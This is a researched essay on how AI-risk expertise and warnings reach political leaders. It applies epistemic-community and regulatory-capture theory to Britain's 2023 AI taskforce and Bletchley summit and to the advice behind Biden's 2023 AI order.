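# How AI risk expertise reaches heads of government, and whose counts

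## Epistemic communities, credibility and capture

Heads of government base their decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) largely on what other people tell them. Since 2023, presidents, prime ministers and the Chinese leadership have heard about the abilities and dangers of AI systems from company executives, academic scientists, state testing bodies, scientific panels and personal advisers. These sources often disagree. Some warn that advanced AI could kill enormous numbers of people or escape human control, while others regard such warnings as a distraction or a sales pitch. Political scientists were studying how expert knowledge reaches people in power, and whose knowledge gets there, long before AI became a matter for governments. Their best-known concept is the epistemic community, which the American political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gave its standard form in *Introduction*,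 the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*.

Leaders depend on go-betweens because they have little time for AI, and few could understand a technical evaluation even if they had time. A prime minister may deal with a war, a budget and a hospital strike in one morning. This dependence predates AI, because states have taken on more and more technical work. According to Haas, the world had 70 independent countries with 850 ministries between them around 1950, and 140 countries with 2,500 ministries by 1975. The American federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. Leaders who delegate to all these people still expect to stay in control.

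A claim about AI usually travels in stages. A source makes it, an adviser or minister picks it up, the leader hears a version of it, and a decision may follow. Suppose a laboratory runs a capability evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do, and finds that the model answers certain questions about dangerous viruses better than most biologists. The laboratory's write-up gives the number of questions, the comparison group and the reasons why the result may not carry over to a real weapon. The adviser has room for two paragraphs, and the leader, between meetings, hears that the new model could help a terrorist build a virus. Nobody has lied, but the leader lacks the information to weigh this conclusion, and whoever chose which conclusion to pass on has already made much of the decision. Many claims also skip a stage, as when a chief executive phones the president directly.

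### Haas's theory

Haas defines an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" whose claim to know things that matter for policy carries authority. The members may come from quite different disciplines. What they have in common is:

1. principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act at all;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
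3. notions of validity, meaning standards, set inside the group, for judging whether a piece of knowledge is sound;
4. a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

Economists as a whole fail this definition because they share training and methods but no single policy aim. Keynesian economists might meet it. Interest groups fail it for a different reason, and Haas offers a rough test. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on and look for another argument. In the special issue's example from the politics of whaling, the cetologists (scientists who study whales) were an epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists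 were a lobby.

Two features of the theory matter for AI. First, the standards of validity are the group's own, and Haas doubts that outsiders could always recognise or apply them. Second, the theory concerns a community's influence, not whether its advice is correct. Haas treats knowledge as accepted belief, which may or may not be correct, so a community can be united, respected and influential even when it is wrong.

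The mechanism starts with uncertainty, which for Haas means lacking an account of how a physical or social process works, how it connects with other processes, and what would probably follow from acting on it. Experts supply that account. Guesses about a rival's intentions and the bare odds of an event do not count. Haas cites the philosopher Jon Elster's view that decision makers can generally list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them, which bears on cases where an AI researcher gives a minister a percentage chance of disaster. Leaders do not always notice how little they understand, and it often takes a crisis to make them seek help. Experts can also create the crisis by publishing a finding that reaches the news.

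Experts give leaders their interpretation of the data, which frames what kind of problem this is, who stands to lose and which responses are workable. A leader may choose freely among three options without knowing that the experts have already ruled out a fourth. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

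Finally, members of the community take posts in ministries and international secretariats, which Haas calls institutionalisation. The community's view of the problem then no longer depends on a leader's attention, because its members work in the offices that draft the next paper.

### Ozone and nuclear arms

The theory's main example is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, were breaking it down. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, traced what followed through more than thirty interviews and the files of the United Nations Environment Programme and the US State Department. He found a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered the evidence, took it to governments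 and manufacturers, and helped both to write their policies. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members according to Haas, includes Molina and Rowland, scientists at Harvard, NASA, Germany's Max Planck Institute for Chemistry and the British Antarctic Survey, and two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. The third step of the mechanism was therefore well under way before the treaty existed.

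For a decade the case for limiting CFCs rested on models that no minister could have checked. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes occur in the stratosphere. Most models included about 150 of these or fewer, and the modellers ran them a hundred years ahead. Small changes in the assumptions had large effects. If CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year, the projected harm to health was 90 per cent greater than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. Then in 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. Other scientists could repeat this measurement, some of them by flying into the hole. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in September 1987.

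Haas credits the community with affecting both the timing and the strictness of the rules. He thinks its most important achievement was shifting the positions of the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because that changed the situation for everyone else. Its influence was uneven. Britain could block stronger controls in the European Community's committee, which worked by consensus, and the twelve member states did not agree on a ban until March 1989. DuPont was developing substitutes, so its scientific advice and commercial interest may well have been aligned by the end.

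Nuclear arms control is the more instructive case for AI because, as Adler (1992) notes in *The emergence of cooperation*, nobody had any experience of a nuclear war between two armed powers. What leaders expected of such a war, and of attempts to control it, came from theories and abstract models produced by a fairly small group of Americans. Some were physicists who had worked in the wartime laboratories. Others were economists and mathematicians at universities and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter wrote influential reports on how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to a surprise attack. The group's central idea was that each side is safest when neither can gain by striking first. It implies that a good defence against missiles can make war more likely, since a side that feels protected has less reason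 to hold back.

Eisenhower responded to the shock of the Soviet Sputnik launch in 1957 by bringing scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, which gave several of the arms controllers access to him. One member, Jerome Wiesner, had earlier directed the staff of a government study of civil and military defence, and wrote that it convinced him that protecting the American people in a global nuclear war "was not really feasible". It is hard to say how much persuading Eisenhower needed, since his own reaction to the idea of nuclear war was that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

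The American government eventually based its negotiating position on the group's ideas, Soviet officials absorbed them, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. Adler notes, though later writers tend to omit it, that the arms controllers were several factions held together by common opponents, among them strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. Most senior officers found the theories odd. So a community can have influence without agreeing on everything, provided its members agree on enough and know whom they are arguing against.

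People who warn of AI catastrophe are in a position more like the arms controllers' than the ozone scientists'. The event they warn about has not happened, and their case relies on theory, analogy and partial tests. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Adler's article compares the arms controllers to the forum's own community. The writer had already used the article to draw lessons for governing military AI.

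### When experts get their way, and when they don't

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, collected the conditions under which other scholars had proposed that experts persuade policymakers. The issue should be politically salient, and uncertain because it is new or complex. Leaders are easier to persuade when they are unhappy with existing policy. The experts need access to all the key decision makers, and they have more influence while people are still settling the terms of the debate than at the moment of decision. They do better if their proposals fit the norms of the institutions they are addressing, if their field has respected quantitative data, and if they study a natural system rather than a social one. It also helps if their rivals are less united or less sure of what they want.

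AI meets the first of these conditions about as well as any subject could. It only partly meets the condition about the policy field. Data are plentiful, but people dispute what a test score implies outside the test. The dangers also depend at least as much on what people do with the systems as on the systems themselves.

Cross adds that cohesion inside the group matters more than scholars had allowed. This cohesion comes from competitive selection, long training, frequent meetings (especially small informal ones), shared professional norms and a common culture. In the European Union, for example, when national capitals give senior military officials instructions that conflict with a consensus in their committee, the officials often stay away and send a deputy to read the instructions out. Such strong cohesion can lead members to dismiss opponents who are sometimes right, a problem Cross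 does not dwell on. Haas cites a 1988 interview in which a scientist from a nongovernmental organisation called the other side of the ozone dispute "Martians".

Cross also disagrees with the view that experts' influence rises with uncertainty. Uncertainty gives experts an opportunity, but a group may need to have established its credibility before the crisis to use it. This would favour people a leader already knows.

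Haas concedes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the issue and technical merit counts for less. Experts on AI are ordinarily split in this way. Cross reports that David Toke and Ronald Krebs think the literature takes experts' access to leaders for granted, when others competing for a leader's attention may be more convincing. Krebs also suspects that experts often reflect their career interests or their own country's strategic outlook. He distinguishes technical questions, such as the effects of pollution, where experts may well dominate, from the basic questions of international politics, on which leaders seldom consult them. AI raises technical questions, such as whether a model can find flaws in software, and political ones, such as whether to slow down American companies while Chinese ones carry on.

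A more damaging objection is that politicians choose the experts who suit them, so the community supports decisions more than it causes them. Haas acknowledged that leaders may seek advice to justify a policy they have already picked, or to support a decision to wait and watch, and that they can spread the blame if things go wrong. Cross notes that even the arms controllers owed their start to a government that selected them. Haas replies that experts whom leaders call in for political reasons sometimes end up steering policy somewhere the leaders had not meant to go. That surely happens, but it has to be shown case by case. Papers in the 1992 issue tried to show it by comparing the beliefs of policymakers in one country over time, and by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. For a single leader, usually only the first comparison is available, between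 what the leader wanted before the briefing and what they wanted after it.

The scholarship also has a selection problem. Researchers mostly studied treaties that governments had signed, then looked for the experts behind them. Anthony Zito, who studied European policy on acid rain, admitted to choosing an easy case. Expert groups that had access, cohesion and a good argument but still had no influence are much rarer in this literature than they must be in reality.

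Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, goes further than any of these critics. Haas treats knowledge and power as separate, with experts linking them, whereas in Jasanoff's theory of co-production knowledge and power produce each other. *'It's like these scientists own the rains'* applies this theory to disaster warnings in Malawi, where what counts as credible or scientific depends on institutional authority and funding as well as evidence. Forecasting models that outside bodies have validated often take precedence there over the knowledge of people who live with the floods, partly because officials prefer standardised methods. Similarly, someone decides which AI dangers to test for, and without a test there is no number to put in the briefing. Companies have a large say in that decision because they own the most capable models and most of the computing power for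 studying them. One can accept all this and still think that some claims are better supported than others.

### Credibility, legitimacy and capture

A leader who cannot check a claim has to go by its credibility, meaning whether it seems to meet proper standards of evidence. Credibility is the audience's judgment, and it can be wrong in either direction. The leader bases it on whatever signs are available, such as a Nobel prize, a government letterhead, or a good experience with the same adviser on another subject.

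Legitimacy, unlike credibility, depends on whether people regard the advice as the product of a fair process that took account of the interests of those it affects. A company's own test report may be highly credible, since nobody knows the model better, and still strike critics as illegitimate because the company assessed its own model. Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, concluded that efforts to put science to use work better when they strengthen credibility, legitimacy and salience (relevance to the decision at hand) together. *From regional climate models to usable information* interprets this work to mean that information falls short if it has too little of any one of the three.

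That finding has more evidence behind it than most in this area. *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists warn the public about eruptions, reports that Cash and colleagues used more than thirty cases. They attribute the need for translation to experts and decision makers having different expectations about what counts as reliable evidence, what makes an argument convincing and how to describe uncertainty. An adviser who translates well is very valuable, but it is very hard for a leader to detect one who does it badly or with an agenda.

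Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads policy to serve the industry instead of the public. (Haas uses "capture" differently, to describe ozone scientists gaining control of decision-making channels.) In the classic statement of the idea, from 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that control over who may enter the market is one of the things they most want from the state. His example was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk carrier to start up since its creation in 1938. On this view, an industry's request for regulation is no evidence of public spirit, an argument often made by people who distrust the AI companies' calls for licensing.

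After the 2008 financial crisis, the legal scholar James Kwak described a gentler form of capture, cultural capture, which requires neither payment nor pressure. Officials sincerely adopt the industry's view because they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially. Kwak's idea seems a better fit than Stigler's for a head of government, who has little to gain from a job at an AI company but is often exposed to its founder's charm.

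Cultural capture is easy to allege and hard to refute. A prime minister may agree with the laboratories because of capture or because the laboratories are right, and agreement alone does not show which. It helps to know whether anyone without a stake had checked the claim, whether the leader heard a serious opponent, and whether the resulting policy imposed any burden on the industry. Haas's test is whether the claim's proponents would drop it if the evidence turned against it, which is also relevant but can rarely be tested in practice.

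### Who speaks to leaders about AI

Five groups have dominated the debate about AI risk. Company leaders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, build the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), know them better than anyone and make money from them. Researchers worried about catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's systems, think AI could cause mass death or escape human control. Other researchers, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and tend to see talk of extinction as a distraction from them. Sceptics of rapid progress, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to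 change society over decades, much as electricity did. Opponents of regulation, most prominently the investor Marc Andreessen, argue that rules would stifle a valuable technology and give China the lead.

The groups overlap. Amodei belongs to both the first and the second, which is partly why the executives' warnings are so hard to assess. Whether any of the five groups is an epistemic community in Haas's sense is disputed.

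Given the theory and the complaints against it, the things to find out about any AI claim that reached a head of government are these:

1. Who carried the claim to the leader? The carrier may be a different person from the source, with different reasons for passing it on.
2. What evidence did it rest on? A measurement, a test under artificial conditions, a forecast and a hunch can all arrive in the same confident sentence.
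3. Who could check it? If only the company that made the claim had access to the model, the answer is nobody.
4. Which rival claims did the leader hear? Absence from the room tells one little about the quality of an argument.
5. What did the leader then do? This has to include what the leader was already planning, since a decision that comes after a briefing may owe nothing to it.

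## Britain in 2023: from Sunak's meeting with the laboratories to Bletchley Park

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, claimed that AI might end human life. Nine weeks later, on 24 May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed "existential threats" with the heads of three leading AI companies. In November he brought 28 countries together for a summit on AI safety.

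### Two open letters and a meeting

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers that powerful technologies pose to humanity. In an open letter, it called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and raised more ordinary questions about propaganda and jobs.

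The signatories presented no new evidence. Their notes cite earlier books and papers, starting with a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The campaigners were therefore relying partly on people who criticised their main worry.

In April the British technology investor Ian Hogarth made a similar case in the *Financial Times*. He warned that "God-like AI could be a force beyond our control or understanding", according to Longreads' summary of the essay, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). Hogarth distinguished the harm AI was already doing to particular groups from a danger that could quickly affect all life on Earth. He also thought it would probably take a catastrophe to get governments' attention. The British government appointed him to a post about two months later.

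Sunak's ministers were then treating AI mostly as an industry to build. On 24 April they announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce to develop British models that would rival ChatGPT and strengthen the country's "sovereign" capabilities (law firm Akin Gump, *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million*, 2023). The announcement focused on health care, education and economic growth, and the models were to be "safe and reliable".

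A month later Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the UK government's readout, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and the three men agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The readout is mostly optimistic, predicting that AI will "improve life dramatically", and it omits who raised the existential threats and what evidence they offered. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, whose company owns Google DeepMind, and they discussed opportunities for growth.

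On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, though no leader of Meta did. The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism and almost nothing that anyone could check, so a minister could do little with it except look at who had signed. The signatories were eminent, which gave the statement a lot of credibility in the sense used in the previous section.

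Sunak announced the summit in June. By then, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" about the statement. By the time the government named the taskforce's chair on 18 June, the group's immediate job had become safety research ahead of the summit. Within eight weeks, the £100 million had moved from building models towards studying their dangers. The warnings probably contributed a good deal to this shift. But Sunak also wanted Britain to lead the international discussion, as the May readout shows, and nobody else had yet claimed the lead on safety.

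### The advisers and what they owned

Hogarth chaired the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described him as the founder of the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and as co-author of an annual report on the state of AI. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, on the model of the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Hogarth, an investor, had warned of "God-like AI" in April and had a budget and direct access to the prime minister in June, whereas Haas's ozone scientists took years to get as far.

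Hogarth advertised for staff on Twitter, saying he had "£100m to spend on AI safety". Someone with no connection to him copied the advertisement to the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement for doing the most good with one's resources, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. The post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, recommended Hogarth as someone who seemed to take existential risk seriously.

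In September Hogarth told a House of Lords committee that the technology department had at the start only one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the minister (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). After eleven weeks he had recruited ten researchers, some of whom could have earned ten times as much in the private sector. He had wanted them because the companies were testing their own models, which he called "marking their own homework". He described the companies' efforts as "earnest" but thought the arrangement could not continue.

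Hogarth himself held shares in Anthropic, one of the three companies whose chiefs Sunak had met in May, and in Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera, according to the UK government's publication *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty, a British AI company outside the taskforce's scope, at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He also arranged to make no personal profit from Stability AI. He told the Lords that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job.

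These terms are strict and address the financial motive about as well as one could ask, but the public couldn't see them at the time. When the committee's chair asked for details, the department's top official, Munby (2023), replied that the agreement was commercially sensitive and gave only an outline. The department has since published the details.

Sunak appointed Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford as his representatives for the summit. Black was a former deputy national security adviser. Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, a firm that finds people who might start technology companies and invests in them. He says on his website that he had already led the design of the taskforce. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with him, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in 2022. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* shows that Clifford personally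 held shares in several dozen companies, and that a relative worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, and spent time on secondment to the technology department. The UK government first published the document in October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

The third adviser, Henry de Zoete, got less attention. He worked inside 10 Downing Street as Sunak's adviser on AI, and his official biography credits him with leading the national AI strategy, including the summit and the testing institute that grew out of the taskforce. He had been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, where he worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. Clifford chaired a research funding agency that Cummings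 had conceived, and Cummings had brought Hassabis into the government's scientific meetings during the pandemic. Critics of Sunak's AI policy looked mainly for effective altruists around him. They might have paid more attention to this older circle, which connected Downing Street with technology founders before anyone there discussed the risk of extinction from AI. This fits Cross's suggestion that a crisis favours people who earned their credibility before it started.

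### The summit

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech. He also told the public that they did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. His later actions were largely consistent with all three messages.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre. Clifford had announced that only 100 people could come because the site was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Six days after the summit ended, he and a senior official, Emran Mian, answered questions from MPs. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the fullest account of how they had organised it. All 28 countries, including China and the United States, attended the first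 day. On the second day the technology secretary chaired a meeting of their ministers, while Sunak chaired a separate session for the G7 countries, a few like-minded governments and nine companies. Seven of the companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The other two were Mistral, a French developer of openly available models, and one of Elon Musk's companies.

All 28 countries signed the Bletchley declaration, in which they recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. Clifford told the MPs that the declaration covers both AI helping a terrorist to build a biological weapon and damage to society from the wide use of AI. It does not use the word "extinction" and is much milder than the sentence of 30 May, which is probably why China and the United States could both sign. The countries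 also commissioned a scientific report, with Bengio as chair. As Clifford said, the declaration "is not a treaty", so it is not binding.

The nine companies made a more concrete agreement to let governments test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford acknowledged that this too was voluntary and that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) to do the testing, with Hogarth as chair.

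Each roundtable opened with a presentation of the taskforce's early results, and Mian conceded that much of this work had not been peer reviewed. Clifford considered the risk from the models of the day "relatively low" but argued for urgency because of the models to come. He expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, which was rumoured to have cost about $60 million. More spending had produced more capable models, and neither the government nor the developers could predict what a new model would be able to do. Hogarth had made a similar argument to the Lords, telling them that the computing power available to a model had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years.

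The case consisted of an extrapolation and an admission of ignorance. It was a reasonable argument for building a team that could test models. It was very thin evidence about whether humanity would survive, and to their credit, the advisers mostly didn't use it that way.

After the summit, Sunak interviewed Musk on a stage in London. Musk had signed the pause letter in March and started his own AI company the same year. He told Sunak that AI would be the most disruptive force in history and that a time would come when nobody needed a job. Sunak did little to test Musk's answers, and he gave no trade unionist or academic critic a similar hour.

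Sunak did not legislate. The MPs' committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the government left it out of its programme for the new session of Parliament. Mian explained that ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. The warnings changed Sunak's agenda, his diplomacy and a £100 million budget, but his view of regulation stayed about the same.

### Critics, and the replies

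On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the main trade union federations of Britain and the United States, sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), by Cantwell-Corn, a campaigner at Connected by Data, one of the three groups that organised the letter, sets out their case. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that dwelt on remote risks, when most people were more likely to lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm. They also complained that the companies behind the systems were now trying to "shape the rules". The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank with no obvious stake in the dispute, also noted complaints about a "narrow cast list", though it later judged that the summit had worked out well for Sunak.

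In September, Baroness Harding had made a related point to Hogarth in the Lords. She said that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth, eleven weeks into the job, asked for patience and called this "a sequencing challenge", with national security first and other subjects to follow. He pointed out that the board included a deputy national security adviser, a practising family doctor and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

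The same month, the government closed a board of eight independent experts who advised on how public bodies used algorithms, for instance to predict welfare fraud. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that it did so without a public announcement. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, said that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. He called the focus on human-level AI "a misleading framing" because it gave a government no guidance on what to do now. A spokesperson replied that the members had served fixed terms and that the department would draw on a wider pool of experts. This is the best evidence for the charge of crowding out, because one channel of advice closed as another opened, but it doesn't prove a connection. Former insiders told The Record that ministers had been losing interest in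 the board for years.

Lawrence had also warned the Lords of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", because large companies wanted to keep their models closed and avoid disruption. His own post at Cambridge is the DeepMind Professorship of Machine Learning, and it is hard to find a senior AI expert in Britain with no tie to the companies.

A further charge concerned links to effective altruism. Laurie Clarke made it in a Politico investigation, "How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", and The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, pursued it in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). The Citizens reported that David Krueger, one of the taskforce's first two expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had been a technical adviser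 to Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, and had been living with its executive director when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he was then a researcher. Christiano's research centre was a partner for the summit. The department did not respond to The Citizens' questions.

These ties existed, but the article makes too much of some of them. Its description of effective altruism as centred on earning money to give away fits only one strand of the movement, and its list of connections includes Google's grants to Bengio's institute in Montreal, which have nothing to do with effective altruism. Some of the overlap also arose because few people had worked on the dangers of advanced models by 2023, and effective altruist money had paid for much of that work, so any government hiring in a hurry would have found the same people. This makes a deliberate takeover less likely, but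 it doesn't answer the complaint, because the choice to hire from this field first was itself contested. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) nevertheless alleged a takeover: "The weirdos have captured Westminster."

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes the objection more carefully, arguing that talk of existential risk often drew attention away from passing laws and enforcing existing ones against companies. Clifford and Mian rejected the premise. Clifford told MPs that he did not accept the division between long-term and short-term risks, and that bias was a safety risk too. One presentation at Bletchley showed a model giving less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Mian said that reporters had "massively oversold" the split between civil society and the technical organisations, and that the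 published guest list included civil society groups of every sort.

Their argument about the programme had merit, but their argument about regulation was weaker. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, noted that public bodies had filed only six reports under the government's voluntary standard for disclosing their algorithms, while the White House was giving American agencies detailed instructions. Mian answered that Britain was moving very quickly, at least on safety.

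The outcome also fits poorly with the theory that doomsayers captured British policy. The people most frightened of AI had asked for a halt to training, and Sunak never came close to that. He adopted the part of their programme that the companies could accept, which was state testing with the companies' consent. Cultural capture by the laboratories explains this better than capture by effective altruists does, although a prime minister who disliked regulation and wanted investment would have chosen the same policy without any outside influence.

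### From safety to security

Within weeks of Labour's election win in July 2024, the new government asked Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit on catastrophic risk for Sunak, to write a plan for AI. His AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, focused on growth and contained 50 measures, all of which ministers said they would take forward. Keir Starmer then made him his AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid post reporting directly to the prime minister, to advise on getting more AI into the economy. Clifford would presumably see no contradiction between this work and the summit, since he had told MPs in 2023 that his was "not a doom and gloom story". Shearer and Davies (2025), in *Code Dependency*, found Labour's early rhetoric on AI "bullish and deferential", and argued that its approach could strengthen the monopolies of the big technology firms.

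His investments caused more trouble this time. The conditions of the job barred him from new AI investments and from procurement decisions, and he sold his shares in Faculty. But Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* used a freedom of information request to obtain a longer list of interests than the public register, covering nearly 500 technology firms, 449 of them through Entrepreneur First. The same outlet found that the register omitted his role at an AI investment fund run by the advisory firm Hakluyt. The department said he had declared everything relevant to it in full. If so, the fault lay with the officials who decided what to publish, as it had with Hogarth's agreement.

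In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber-attacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The presentation about working-class users, which Clifford had cited as proof of a broad view of safety, would have had no obvious place in the new remit. Hogarth's promise to get to other subjects after national security no longer fit the remit either.

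Clifford announced in June 2025 that he was stepping down as the prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, succeeded him. She had earlier worked on governance at OpenAI. De Zoete returned to government in March 2026 as an adviser on investment and AI in the technology department. By the autumn he was director of the institute, which he had helped to set up for Sunak three years before.

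## The United States in 2023 and 2024: who informed Biden's AI order

On 4 May 2023, almost three weeks before Rishi Sunak received the AI company chiefs in London, two of the same men were at the White House. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had come with Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google to see the vice president, Kamala Harris. President Joe Biden dropped in. Six months later he signed Executive Order 14110, which told federal agencies to make companies report on their most powerful models. (An executive order is a directive by which a president instructs federal agencies without a new law.)

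### Company chiefs in May, critics in June

According to the White House (2023) readout, the four chief executives were the only people at the meeting from outside the government. Most of Biden's senior staff attended, including his chief of staff Jeff Zients, Zients's deputy Bruce Reed, the science adviser Arati Prabhakar and the national security adviser Jake Sullivan. The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI* quotes Biden telling the visitors that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", and that he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society. He may only have been polite, but he was asking companies he might regulate to advise him on the purpose of that regulation.

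The readout covers risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but not the "existential threats" that appear in Sunak's readout of 24 May. One likely reason is that Biden's staff already had an agenda. In October 2022 they had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and in February 2023 Biden had ordered agencies to root out bias in the AI they used. At the May meeting officials urged the companies to follow the Blueprint.

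Biden heard from a very different group on 20 June in San Francisco. Biden (2023), in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, said that he wanted "to hear directly from the experts" because "I have a lot to learn". MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI* names eight of them:

- Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems;
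- Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who runs the Center for Humane Technology;
- Jim Steyer, head of the children's media charity Common Sense Media;
- Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich of Stanford University;
- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI;
- Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley chemist;
- Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy.

Harris described the closed session in WUNC's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). The group discussed discrimination, predictive policing, mistakes in face recognition and AI's promise for cancer drugs, but not specific regulations. Harris talked to Biden about "truth, trust and democracy". A fake video of the president announcing a military draft had already gone viral. The interviewer also raised Harris's claim in March that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance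 of human extinction from our inability to control AI. Harris avoided giving his own number. The statistic came from a 2022 survey in which only 162 researchers answered that question, a weak basis for a claim about half of the field.

People who study AI's present harms got their own meeting with the president, which Sunak never gave them. Neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio attended, nor did anyone who opposed regulation on principle. Industry had other ways to reach Biden. The day before, he had attended a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI who sat on Microsoft's board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). The critics also had connections, as Reed had worked for Steyer at Common Sense Media before he returned to the White House in 2021.

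### The staff and the voluntary commitments

Neither meeting produced a policy. The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) collected press reports the day after the second one. These reports show that the policy work was happening in Zients's office, which was meeting on AI several times a week, partly to win new commitments from the developers.

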